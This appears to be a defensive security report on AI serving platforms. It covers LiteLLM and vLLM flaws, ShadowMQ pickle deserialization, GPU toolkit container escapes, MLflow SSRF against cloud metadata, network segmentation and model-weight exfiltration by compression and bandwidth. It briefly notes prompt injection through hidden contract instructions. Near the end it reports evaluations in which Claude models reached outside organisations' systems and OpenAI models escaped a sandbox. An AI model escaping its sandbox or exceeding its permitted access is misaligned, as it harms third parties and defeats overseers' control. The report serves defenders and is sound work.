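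A gateway receives requests and forwards them, so it rarely needs to start a shell, a download tool or a separate Python program. Microsoft describes the launch of such a program as the earliest useful sign of the LiteLLM intrusion, and publishes searches that look for it. The searches also check the new program for references to environment variables or database passwords, which makes false alarms less likely.

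The alert comes too late to protect the first secrets, because the intruder's commands read them almost immediately, but it can reduce the financial loss. If the company in the example replaced the provider key after one hour instead of 48, it would lose $500 instead of $24,000. Responding that quickly requires someone who receives the alert at night and has permission to take the gateway offline.

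LiteLLM starts local MCP servers as separate programs, so a company that uses them needs exceptions to the alert, and an intruder's program may match one. Running MCP servers on another machine avoids this. The alert also misses code that runs inside the application's own process. In the RAGFlow case, it might have caught the intruder installing the hidden code, but not the later theft of keys. Monitoring the application's files for changes would have been more useful in that case.

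### Central control and concentrated risk

A running gateway needs a usable provider key for each request it forwards, as well as a connection to its database. It also has to read the prompts and answers that pass through it. Anyone who controls the gateway process can get all of these, however carefully the company stores its keys and database credentials.

The gateway can still be the safer choice. If each of the 50 callers has a 1% chance of leaking its key in a given year, there will be one leak every two years on average. Leaks would then cost the company an average of about $12,000 a year with the shared provider key, compared with about $100 with capped virtual keys. An intruder would have to take over the gateway roughly every other year to cancel out the difference.

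This calculation overstates the case for the gateway in two ways. It counts only the model bill, while an intruder on the gateway can also steal prompts and use its MCP connections. It also compares the gateway with an especially bad alternative. If their provider allows it, many companies could instead get a separate key for each application and set a limit on each one. They would avoid the shared key without creating a single place that holds everything.

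A company with two applications and one provider is probably better off with separate provider keys, because a gateway adds another server to patch and another supplier whose packages the company has to trust. A gateway is much more useful with 50 callers and several providers, because the company can cut off one caller in seconds and has one record of who used which model. The company can also run more than one gateway. If the payroll department's gateway has its own server, database and provider account, an intruder on the general gateway doesn't automatically get payroll's keys.

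## Segmentation inside the AI platform

Giving payroll its own gateway protects little if an intruder on the general gateway can connect to payroll's gateway over the internal network. Many internal networks start out flat, meaning any service can connect to any other. Segmentation reduces the number of other services an intruder can reach after breaking into one.

People can also get some AI services to open connections without breaking into them first. vLLM can fetch an image from a web address in a caller's request, and its security page warns that a caller could supply the address of an internal service. vLLM also has an optional demonstration tool that runs Python code written by the model, in a container with no network isolation by default. If a supplier hid instructions in a contract and the model followed them, the code it wrote might be able to connect to other machines on the company's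 network.

### Models spread over several machines

A large model may not fit into the GPU memory of one machine, so vLLM can split it across several. In tensor parallelism, the machines divide the calculations within each layer of the model and exchange partial results for every token (a word or piece of a word). In pipeline parallelism, each machine handles different layers and passes its results to the next. Machines may also send each other the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed.

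vLLM's documentation describes all of this traffic as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. Much of the traffic relies on PyTorch, the machine learning toolkit vLLM is built on. According to PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, the toolkit's distributed functions send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and carry out the work they receive without checking it. Anyone with access to the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the user who started the program. TensorFlow, another machine learning toolkit, has a server with the same weaknesses. Both projects give performance as the reason and rely on a trusted network, as Ray did.

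The performance argument is fairly good for the data that GPUs exchange, because there is so much of it. The argument is weaker for the small control messages that coordinate the machines, since checking who sent them should take very little time.

Isolating these channels is also harder than it sounds. vLLM's `--kv-ip` setting was supposed to keep the KV cache service on a private network, but PyTorch's TCPStore, which the processes use to coordinate, listened on every interface whatever address the operator gave, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*. An attacker who could connect could take control of the server by sending it malicious data. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes another channel that vLLM opened on all interfaces of the main machine whenever a deployment covered several machines, although vLLM used it only for tensor parallelism between them.

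An operator could therefore have followed the instructions and still left ports open. vLLM's current guide warns that the TCPStore may listen on every interface even if vLLM runs on a single machine. A firewall that blocks everything except the API port is more dependable than the program's own settings, and a connection test from a neighbouring machine will show whether the firewall works.

### The ShadowMQ flaws

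Several competing projects had nearly the same flaw in these internal channels. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces it to the combination of ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, and pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and uses pickle to turn it back into a Python object. The projects used this function on connections that required no login, so an attacker who could supply a message could run code on the receiving machine.

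Some of the projects copied the flaw from each other. The vulnerable file in SGLang, another model server, begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the root cause to Meta's Llama framework, where Oligo first noticed the pattern, but Oligo gives no example of a project that copied Meta's code. The unsafe function belongs to a popular library, so some developers may have made the same mistake independently.

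| Project | Identifier | Response, as of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unfixed; a newer, unaffected engine is the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that the sender knows a shared secret |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
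| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

vLLM's developers decided not to fix the flaw in the old engine, although Oligo lists it as fixed. They explain in the advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* reproduces, that the engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and that the repair would have been "fairly invasive". They advise anyone who still uses it across several machines to keep those machines on a secure network.

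That advice has a limit, because in the old engine the secondary machines connect to the primary one and load what it sends them. A firewall can't block this connection because the model can't run without it, so an intruder who takes over the primary machine can probably take over the rest. It therefore makes sense to treat all the machines that serve one model as a single unit. They can connect to each other on any port, the gateway can connect only to the API port, and nothing else can connect.

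Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. It recognised them by the first bytes of their replies, which identify the library but not the program using it, so many may have nothing to do with AI. Oligo demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but doesn't report any attacks by real intruders.

Large GPU clusters often carry traffic between machines on a second, faster network. Kubernetes network rules usually don't apply there, so the operator has to configure the network switches to keep different teams' or customers' traffic separate.

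### Nine connections out of 56

Suppose the purchasing company runs eight services on one Kubernetes cluster: the chat interface, MCP server, workflow builder, notebook, gateway, vector database, model server and the gateway's Postgres database. Each can connect to the other seven, so there are 56 possible connections, counting each direction separately.

The company needs only nine connections, listed in the table below. The chat interface and the gateway need five of them to answer questions. Three more allow the MCP server to start workflows in the workflow builder, and the workflow builder to request drafts from the gateway and load new contracts into the vector database. The ninth allows data scientists to use the gateway from their notebook. Replies travel back over the same connection, so the model server can respond to the gateway without permission to open connections itself.

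Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods, and by default every pod can connect to every other. The operator first writes a policy that blocks all connections in and out of every pod. Further policies then permit the nine connections, identifying pods by their labels. Each connection needs two permissions, one for the caller to connect and one for the receiver to accept. The five services that open connections also need access to the cluster's DNS server, or they can't find the others by name. People often forget to allow this access, and the whole platform then appears to break.

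| Service | Accepts connections from | Port | May connect to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Staff, through a reverse proxy | 8080 | Vector database, gateway, MCP server |
| MCP server | Chat interface | 9000 (the company's choice) | Workflow builder |
| Workflow builder | MCP server; its editors, through a reverse proxy | 5678 | Gateway, vector database |
| Notebook | Data scientists, through a reverse proxy | 8888 | Gateway |
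| Gateway | Chat interface, workflow builder, notebook | 4000 | Model server, Postgres |
| Vector database | Chat interface, workflow builder | 6333 | Nothing |
| Model server | Gateway | 11434 | Nothing |
| Postgres | Gateway | 5432 | Nothing |

The table leaves out connections to the internet, which need rules of their own.

Without the policies, an intruder who gets an administrator's password for the chat interface and runs code there can connect to all seven other services. They can then delete Ollama's models, rewrite a chat template as in the NemoClaw attack, try passwords on Postgres and look for flaws in the workflow builder.

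With the policies in place, the intruder can directly reach only the vector database, gateway and MCP server. The chat interface holds credentials for all three, so the intruder can still search the contracts, use up the chat interface's model budget and call its tools. Segmentation can't prevent this because the chat interface needs those connections to work. A read-only key for the vector database would at least stop the intruder from altering the contracts.

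The intruder may also be able to continue in stages. Breaking into the gateway would let them reach Ollama and Postgres, and breaking into the MCP server would let them reach the workflow builder. Only the notebook is completely out of reach. But each stage requires another flaw or credential and gives the company another chance to notice the intrusion.

The policies help most when an intruder is on a service at the end of the chain. An intruder on the vector database, model server or Postgres could previously connect to seven other services and now can't connect to any. If indirect routes through other services are included, an intruder could still get from one service to another in 20 of the 56 combinations of starting service and target.

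These policies consider only addresses and ports, so the company still needs a reverse proxy to block Ollama's management functions.

### How internal rules fail

Kubernetes stores network policies but leaves their enforcement to a network plug-in. Some plug-ins, including Flannel in its basic form, don't enforce them, yet Kubernetes still accepts the policies without an error. The company's policies could therefore allow only nine connections while all 56 still worked. A short script can check this by trying every connection from inside each pod and confirming that exactly nine succeed.

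The test is worth repeating after every change because standard Kubernetes network policies only add permissions, so a temporary policy that allows everything during an outage overrides the narrow ones until somebody deletes it. Many network plug-ins also don't apply the policies to pods that use their host's network address, which is another common gap.

Shared service accounts can defeat the policies even when the plug-in enforces them. A service account is the identity a pod uses to send requests to the cluster's control system. Pods in the same section of a cluster share one account unless the operator assigns others. If the operator gives the shared account permission to start new pods because the workflow builder needs it, the chat interface gets that permission too. An intruder in the chat interface who can reach the control system can then start a pod with the gateway's label, and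 the policies will let that pod connect to Postgres. Each service therefore needs its own account, and most of the eight services don't need access to the control system.

Notebooks tend to connect zones that the policies separate. In the table, the notebook can reach only the gateway, but a data scientist may soon need access to contracts to test the search function, and then direct access to the model server to try new settings. Each exception is reasonable, but together they give the notebook, which runs any code a user enters, access to most of the platform.

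An administrator's notebook is riskier still if it contains cluster credentials, because anyone who gets into the notebook can change the network policies. They can also use Kubernetes' port forwarding, which reaches a pod through the control plane and usually bypasses those policies. The company can keep these credentials out of notebooks and give each project that uses real contracts its own notebook, with access that ends when the project does.

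Two services can also affect each other through shared storage, without a network connection. vLLM loads files from its cache folders without checking whether anyone has altered them, and loading some of the file formats can run code. If the notebook and a vLLM server share a writable cache folder, someone in the notebook may be able to run code on the model server. Only vLLM's account should be able to write to these folders.

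### The internal AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and used one of its internal AI tools in the attack. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, mentioned only an engineer's laptop and a service container. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) recounts the company's later report, which described more of the attackers' path.

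1. In September, a software engineer downloaded malicious code onto a work computer as part of a fake job interview.
2. On October 20, the attackers used that computer to access the internal AI tool, and compromised the computers of two engineers who worked on Binance's wallets.
3. One of those computers held a token with permission to deploy containers.
4. On October 29, the attackers logged in to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran the script that began the theft.

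AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) cites a person familiar with the theft as saying that only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets. The first engineer apparently wasn't on the wallet team, so the AI tool seems to have connected two groups that Binance meant to keep apart.

Binance's account describes the order in which the attackers reached the machines, but not what the tool was, what permissions it had or how it helped them take over the two computers. The tool may have been able to run commands on other employees' machines, in which case narrower permissions or network rules might have stopped the attack. But if the attackers used it to send colleagues a malicious file, network rules would probably have made no difference. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the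 old controls were too loose.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal argues that the only new element was the victim's AI tool, not the attacker's access to AI. Segal is the chief executive of Cybore, which sells software for detecting suspicious activity in video calls. Segal considers the other steps, including the misuse of an "over-broad deployment permission", conventional and possible without a model.

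Binance describes how the attackers used that permission, so it offers a clearer lesson for segmentation than the AI tool does. A token that can deploy containers lets its holder place a program inside a protected zone, where network rules may treat it as legitimate. Companies should protect deployment tokens as carefully as the services in that zone, and limit each token to the services its owner maintains.

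### Shared GPU machines

Network policies depend on each program staying inside its container. On GPU machines, that isolation has failed more than once because of the software that gives containers access to the GPU.

A container shares its host's kernel, which includes part of the GPU driver. To use the GPU, a program in the container also needs device files, through which it sends instructions to the driver, and software libraries that match the driver's version. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds both when the container starts. It does this with root privileges on the host while handling an image (the package of files from which the container starts) that may have come from an unknown source.

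Wiz found two serious flaws in this process. In CVE-2024-0132, a malicious image could change where a file path led after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it, making the host's files appear inside the container. The attacker could only read these files, but could still take control of the host by sending instructions through the Docker socket. NVIDIA's first fix, released in September 2024 as version 1.16.2, was incomplete, and NVIDIA released another in version 1.17.4.

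The more recent flaw, CVE-2025-23266, became public in July 2025. One of the toolkit's helper programs accepted environment variables from the image, including one that can make a program load extra code. A malicious image could therefore supply code that the helper ran as root on the host. Network policies and restrictions on the container's own user gave no protection, because the malicious code ran before the container's main program started. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw.

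An attacker has to run a malicious image to exploit either flaw. In the purchasing company, that means persuading an employee to run one or stealing permission to deploy containers. The company can reduce the risk by updating the toolkit promptly and allowing only images that it has built or checked. A cloud provider that lets customers run their own images can't restrict them this way, and one malicious customer could have reached all the others on the same machine.

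| Arrangement | What tenants share | What an attacker gains by escaping a container | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers on one host | Kernel, GPU driver and container toolkit | The host and every tenant's containers | Least expensive |
| Virtual machines, each with its own GPUs | Physical machine and hypervisor | The tenant's own virtual machine | Slower starts; idle GPUs are harder to lend |
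| Dedicated hosts | Network, and perhaps storage | The tenant's own host | Unused capacity on every host |

In the second arrangement, a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) assigns each GPU to one virtual machine. The driver and toolkit run inside that virtual machine, so an attacker who escapes a container needs another flaw in the hypervisor or hardware to reach a different tenant. Products such as Kata Containers run each pod in its own small virtual machine, which lets a company keep using Kubernetes.

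Dividing up a GPU is not a substitute for this, because containers that use different parts of the GPU still share the host's kernel and the toolkit. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature prevents jobs from interfering with each other on the GPU by giving each job its own part of the memory and processors, but it would not have stopped either escape.

Dedicated hosts can cost much more than containers. If three teams each use a third of one GPU machine, they can share it using containers, but giving each team a dedicated host would triple the rent. Virtual machines would also let them share it, but a team with an urgent job couldn't easily borrow another team's idle GPUs.

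Containers with a current toolkit are probably good enough for teams in one company that trust each other. Virtual machines are a better choice if one team handles payroll data or runs code from outside, and a provider that serves strangers should treat them as the minimum. Dedicated hosts suit tenants whose model weights are worth the extra rent. These hosts still need network rules, because a tenant on a flat network could connect to another's unprotected PyTorch channels without having to break out of its own host.

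## Outbound traffic, cloud credentials and model weights

The nine permitted connections in the purchasing company's cluster cover only traffic between its own services, but an intruder usually also needs to reach the internet. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the intruder's commands sent the gateway's secrets to an outside server and then downloaded a program. Intruders also prefer their programs to connect out for instructions, because firewalls usually restrict incoming connections much more than outgoing ones.

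### A short list of permitted destinations

If the firewall blocks outgoing connections by default, as Microsoft recommends, the purchasing company's list of exceptions can be short.

| Service | Internet destinations it needs |
|---|---|
| Gateway | The model providers the company pays |
| Chat interface | The identity provider that handles staff logins |
| Workflow builder | The email provider |
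| MCP server | The contract store, if an outside company hosts it |
| Notebook | None, if the company keeps its own copies of packages and models |
| Model server, vector database, Postgres | None |

Ordinary firewall rules identify destinations by IP address. This works poorly for model providers, whose addresses change and may belong to a content delivery network that serves thousands of other websites. Companies therefore often send outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits destinations by hostname.

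The list has two weaknesses even when it works. An intruder on the gateway can open an account with a permitted model provider and send stolen data there as prompts. To stop this, the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and check whose account each request uses. Firewalls also let a server reply to requests from outside, so an intruder who entered through a public page can often collect stolen data in the page's responses.

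### Why DNS needs its own control

A server that can't connect to anything outside may still be able to look up domain names. If a program on it looks up a name under an attacker's domain, the company's DNS server passes the query along until it reaches the attacker's DNS server. The program can send out stolen data by putting it in the name. Intruders on Wiz's decoys used such lookups to find out whether an agent would run commands.

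DNS is a serious risk for credentials but a poor way to steal a large model. A DNS name can have about 250 characters, which leaves room for perhaps 140 bytes of encoded data, so one or two lookups are enough to send out a provider key. A terabyte would take about seven billion lookups, or 83 days at 1,000 lookups a second.

In the purchasing company's cluster, the services that open connections need the cluster's DNS server to find each other, so all of them can potentially send data out through it. The company can configure the server to answer only for internal names and the few outside names on the list. Firewall rules may not be enough. On Amazon's cloud, for example, the standard firewall around each server doesn't filter lookups sent to Amazon's own DNS service, so those lookups need separate rules.

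### Model downloads and package installs

Outbound traffic is harder to restrict on AI platforms than on most servers because engineers constantly install software on them. One Python package may bring in dozens of others. Models often come from Hugging Face, a public site that may deliver large files from different hostnames than its web pages, so an allowlist that looks complete can still block downloads. Anyone can open an account there and upload files, so allowing the site also gives an intruder somewhere to send data. Some AI software contacts the site at startup, even if the model is already on disk, unless operators switch it to offline mode.

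The company can avoid most of this with an internal mirror, a server that fetches approved packages and models and passes them to the other servers. Somebody has to maintain the mirror, and data scientists will ask for exceptions when a new library comes out.

Another approach is to install all packages while building the container image, on a machine that has internet access but no valuable secrets. The finished container then runs with its secrets but without general internet access. There would have been little for the malicious LiteLLM packages to steal on such a build machine, and the running gateway could not have connected to the attackers' domain. Build machines often hold publishing credentials, as LiteLLM's did, so this approach requires keeping those credentials elsewhere.

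### Request forgery and the MLflow flaw

Server-side request forgery is dangerous because it lets an outsider trigger a request from inside the company's network, which can reach addresses that the outsider can't. Any feature that fetches a user-supplied web address may be vulnerable, including vLLM's image fetching.

MLflow, the experiment tracker, has such a feature in its webhooks, which are messages it sends to a chosen web address after events such as the registration of a new model. A user can test a webhook and see the response. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes how MLflow versions before 3.9.0 accepted any webhook address, including internal ones. MLflow then added a check that the address was public.

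The check was incomplete, which led to CVE-2026-64849. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record, describes two ways around it. An attacker could supply the address of their own public server, which passed the check, and have it redirect MLflow to an internal address. MLflow followed the redirect without checking the new address. An attacker could also use DNS rebinding, as in the NemoClaw attack, because MLflow looked up the hostname once for the check and again when it sent the message. In both cases, MLflow returned the internal service's response to the attacker.

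An egress allowlist would have stopped the redirect, because MLflow could not have connected to the attacker's server to receive it. It would not have stopped the rebinding attack, which requires no outside contact except through DNS, but restricting DNS would have. Inside the program, the dependable fix is to check the IP address at the moment of each connection, including after a redirect.

According to Rapid7 (2026), the flaw doesn't bypass MLflow's optional login, so enabling the login would have kept strangers from using either method. Rapid7 lists versions from 3.3.0 as affected, while MITRE's record covers everything before the fix in 3.15.0. Upgrading is still worthwhile for operators of older versions, because request forgery in MLflow predates this flaw. OSV's *MLflow Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026) describes a flaw from 2023 that also gave access to internal servers.

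The new flaw became public on August 17, 2026. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* cites watchTowr, which sells monitoring of exposed systems, as saying that attacks began within hours. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue two days after publication and gave federal agencies two weeks to fix it. WatchTowr told Cyber Daily that its evidence came from honeypots, where attackers were trying to extract cloud credentials. This is good evidence of attempts, but it doesn't show how many companies lost anything.

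### How a cloud server gets its credentials

The attackers were trying to reach the metadata service, which the large cloud providers offer to every virtual machine, usually at the address 169.254.169.254. Programs on the machine can use it to look up details such as the machine's name and region, and to request temporary credentials for the machine's role, the set of permissions the company has given it in its cloud account.

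This design is sensible in most respects because it avoids storing a long-lived cloud key on the server. The original version of the service on Amazon's cloud required no password. It assumed that only the machine itself could reach the address, and request forgery defeats that assumption. If MLflow requests the credentials and passes on the reply, the attacker can usually use them from any computer until they expire, typically after several hours. The attacker can then repeat the request until the flaw is fixed.

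The newer version of Amazon's metadata service requires a session token, which a program has to get with a special type of request and then include in a header with each later request. An attacker who controls only the destination of MLflow's request can't send that type of request or add the header, so the newer version would probably have stopped the theft. Google and Microsoft require a special header for the same reason. On Amazon machines that accept both versions, the operator has to turn off the old one, or an attacker can still use it.

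Session tokens don't stop an intruder who can run code on the server, because that code can send any request, including one for a token. A hop limit can help if the code runs in a container. The limit sets a counter on each network packet. Each router lowers the counter by one and discards the packet if it reaches zero. With a hop limit of one, Amazon's reply containing the session token reaches programs running directly on the server but not a container behind Docker's internal network. Containers that share the host's network address can still receive it.

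The limit also blocks containers with a good reason to use the service, so operators often raise it to two, which removes the protection. A better approach is to give each of these containers its own role and block the metadata address for the rest. The operator should set that block on the machine or in the cluster, since Amazon's standard firewall doesn't filter this traffic.

Narrow roles limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials. MLflow may need to read and write files in only one storage area, but a team in a hurry may give the MLflow server access to all the company's storage, or administrator rights. With a narrow role, the thief can reach only the files MLflow uses. Amazon also lets a company reject requests made with these credentials from outside its network, which makes a stolen copy much harder to use.

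If a role's credentials are stolen, the company has to close the flaw and then tell the cloud provider to reject every credential the role received before a certain time, because there is no password to change. It should also check what the thief created in the meantime, since a new user account would still work after that.

### How long it takes to steal a model

The files MLflow uses may well include model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and without paying for the training. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

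The size of model weights helps the defender. A provider key fits in a DNS lookup, but the largest models take up a terabyte or more. Copying one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 9.3 days, which gives the owner a reasonable chance of noticing.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | 1 terabyte | 62.5 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | 10 gigabytes (100 times smaller) |
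|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 18 years | 2.9 years |

The last row uses RAND's example limit for a server on which researchers can run any code on the weights. RAND suggests that such a server should release less than 1% of the weights' size in a year. (It describes 400 kilobytes an hour as about 100 bits per second, but the correct figure is about 890.) RAND also suggests that each researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model, so the server also needs a limit on the total.

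The smaller sizes in the table matter because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. RAND advises defenders to assume that an attacker will store each weight in 4 bits, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. For a model stored at 16 bits per weight, these two reductions together give the 62.5 gigabytes in the table.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far they could compress a model. Unlike a company compressing a model for everyday use, a thief doesn't need it to run quickly afterwards and can repair a damaged copy later with some extra training. The researchers compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its makers had used. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They call this 16-fold compression, although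 going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

Their higher figures, up to 100-fold and beyond, are extrapolations. They found that larger models lost less numerical accuracy when compressed, but they didn't get a large model working again at those ratios. A 7-billion-parameter model scored only 48.5 on the knowledge test at 1.52 bits per parameter, though it had much less retraining. A defender should probably plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as possible.

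Compression also makes detection less likely. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, so a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1% and copying the full model takes 100 days, the thief succeeds 37% of the time. With 16-fold compression, the theft takes just over six days and succeeds 94% of the time.

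### Bandwidth limits in practice

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced bandwidth limits on its own systems in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than its other controls. Anthropic aimed to lower the limits over time until an intruder would find it very hard to copy the weights before somebody noticed. It didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic reported that, as a side benefit, setting the limits forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

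Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not against nation states or sophisticated insiders. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that contain model weights.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about bandwidth limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly harm legitimate use. Both views make sense in different settings, because a research server needs to release little more than test results, while a public service has to send answers to all its customers. If a million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the average that Brown and colleagues assume, about 30 gigabytes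 leave the service daily. A thief who could use all of that capacity would need only about two days to copy 62.5 gigabytes.

In practice the thief could use only part of the outbound data limit. Brown and colleagues imagine an intruder who hides pieces of the weights inside the model's ordinary answers to fake customer accounts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request and checking customers' identities. The thief would then need many convincing accounts, each of which would leave a record. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests compressing the answers. Text compresses much better than weights do, so the limit could then be lower without delaying customers.

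Software limits may also fail if the intruder controls the server that enforces them. RAND therefore includes hardware-enforced limits in the fourth of its five security levels, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers the fifth level, also calls for hardware to cap the traffic leaving the area that holds the weights, so that the cap works even if nobody detects the theft. It says this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and calls for other controls where it isn't.

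Most companies outside the leading AI developers are in that position. If the purchasing company trained a 10-gigabyte model on its own contracts, a thief could copy it in 2.2 hours at 10 megabits per second. A 100-megabyte adapter would take 80 seconds. A company like this gains more from restricting who can read the files and what its servers can connect to.

### Theft routes that bandwidth limits miss

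- **Cloud storage.** A thief with stolen cloud credentials can download weights directly from the storage service, or copy them to another account there. The traffic never passes through the company's server, so a limit on that server has no effect. The storage service itself has to refuse requests from outside the company's network.
- **Other copies.** RAND points out that one less secure copy is enough, however well the company protects the rest. Backups and a researcher's test server are obvious places to look.
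- **Physical theft and authorised transfers.** Somebody can carry out a disk. Companies also copy weights on purpose, for example to a new data centre, and RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each transfer.
- **Imitation.** A customer can train another model on the answers, which leave the building as legitimate traffic. The result is usually weaker than the original.
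- **Know-how.** RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods behind a model, which a person can pass on in a short conversation or read from a screen. It lists 44 ways to steal them.

### Test environments that were online

A missing outbound rule can go unnoticed for months because an open connection causes no errors. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to run in closed environments, but a misconfiguration had connected those environments to the internet.

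One outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies the partner as Irregular and attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions for each test stated that it had no internet access, and apparently nobody had checked. The earliest incident was in January 2026, but neither company knew about the open connection until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

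Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases, but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. It later searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. One such check, trying to connect to an outside address from inside the environment, would have taken minutes.

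Anthropic now asks its testing partners to allow only one outside connection, to the model's own API, to keep the API keys outside the test environment, and to verify this setup before every evaluation. A simple connection test can't find every weakness, since OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic therefore also wants partners to have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

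An ordinary company can run a simpler version of the same test. A script inside each container tries to reach an outside website by name and by IP address, over IPv4 and IPv6. It also tries to reach the metadata service and an outside DNS server, and to download a package. Only connections on the allowlist should succeed.

A DNS lookup can return an error after the name has left the network, so an error doesn't prove that the lookup was blocked. The script can look up a new, random name under a domain the company owns, and somebody can then check whether that name appears in the domain's DNS logs. If it does, an intruder could send out a key the same way.

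## Default settings, patching and legal duties

The organisation that runs the software has to apply nearly all the controls described so far. The software's makers could do part of that work for everyone by choosing safer default settings, as database makers have already tried to do. About ten years ago, tens of thousands of MongoDB, Redis and Elasticsearch servers were open to the internet, for much the same reasons as Ollama and Ray servers are now.

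### The open databases

MongoDB originally accepted connections at all of a machine's addresses and required no login. According to Shodan's July 2015 post *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a user reported this as a problem in February 2012, and MongoDB took more than two years to change the setting. Shodan found nearly 30,000 MongoDB servers without a login, holding 595 terabytes of data. Two fifths of them ran version 1.8.1, which was already very old. *SoK* (2016), a review of insecure protocol designs, cites a combined count of more than 175,000 open MongoDB, Redis and Memcache servers.

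According to MongoDB's release notes, the change to local-only connections covered just the official packages for the main Linux families, so anyone who installed the database another way still got the old setting. The number of open servers kept rising after Shodan's post, and many ran version 3.0, which was released after the change. Some owners had probably reversed the setting themselves, because an application on another machine can't use a database that accepts only local connections.

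On New Year's Day 2017, attackers began wiping these databases and leaving ransom notes. They did not need a password or a software flaw to get in. The number of victims rose from 200 to 27,000 by January 9, according to SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017). Krebs on Security (2017) reported that rival gangs were replacing each other's notes and that virtually none of the victims who paid got their files back. The attacks then spread to Elasticsearch, and Kroll, a security consultancy, put the combined loss at more than 200 terabytes.

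People disagreed about who was responsible. A statement on Elasticsearch's official forum, quoted by the Infosec Institute, called such losses "easily preventable with proper configuration", implying that operators were at fault. A developer's blog post, *Database security and defaults*, pointed out that administrators who followed the proper instructions were safe, but the default settings exposed everything to the network.

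MongoDB changed the default again in version 3.5.7, making every copy of the server listen only on the local machine unless the operator configures another address, according to its *Bind to localhost by default* (2017). The change reached ordinary users that autumn in version 3.6. TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) predicted that ransom attacks "won't be an issue any more".

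Attacks on exposed MongoDB databases still happen. eSecurityPlanet's *MongoDB Ransomware Is Still Actively Hitting Exposed Databases* reports that the security company Flare found more than 3,100 MongoDB servers open without a login, and that attackers had already wiped 1,416 of them. Flare's *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back* attributes the exposure to tutorials, container images and copied configuration files, which can all undo a safe default. MongoDB's new default also didn't add a login, so an owner who opened the database to a network still had no password protecting it.

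If Shodan's and Flare's counts are comparable, the number of open MongoDB servers fell by about 90%. The new default probably contributed, but the ransom attacks also removed many open servers, and hosted databases became common in the same years. A safer default also doesn't protect every server. Elasticsearch accepted only local connections by default from version 2.0, released in October 2015, yet attackers wiped more than 600 clusters over a year later. Those clusters either ran older versions or had been opened to the network by their owners.

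### Jupyter's login

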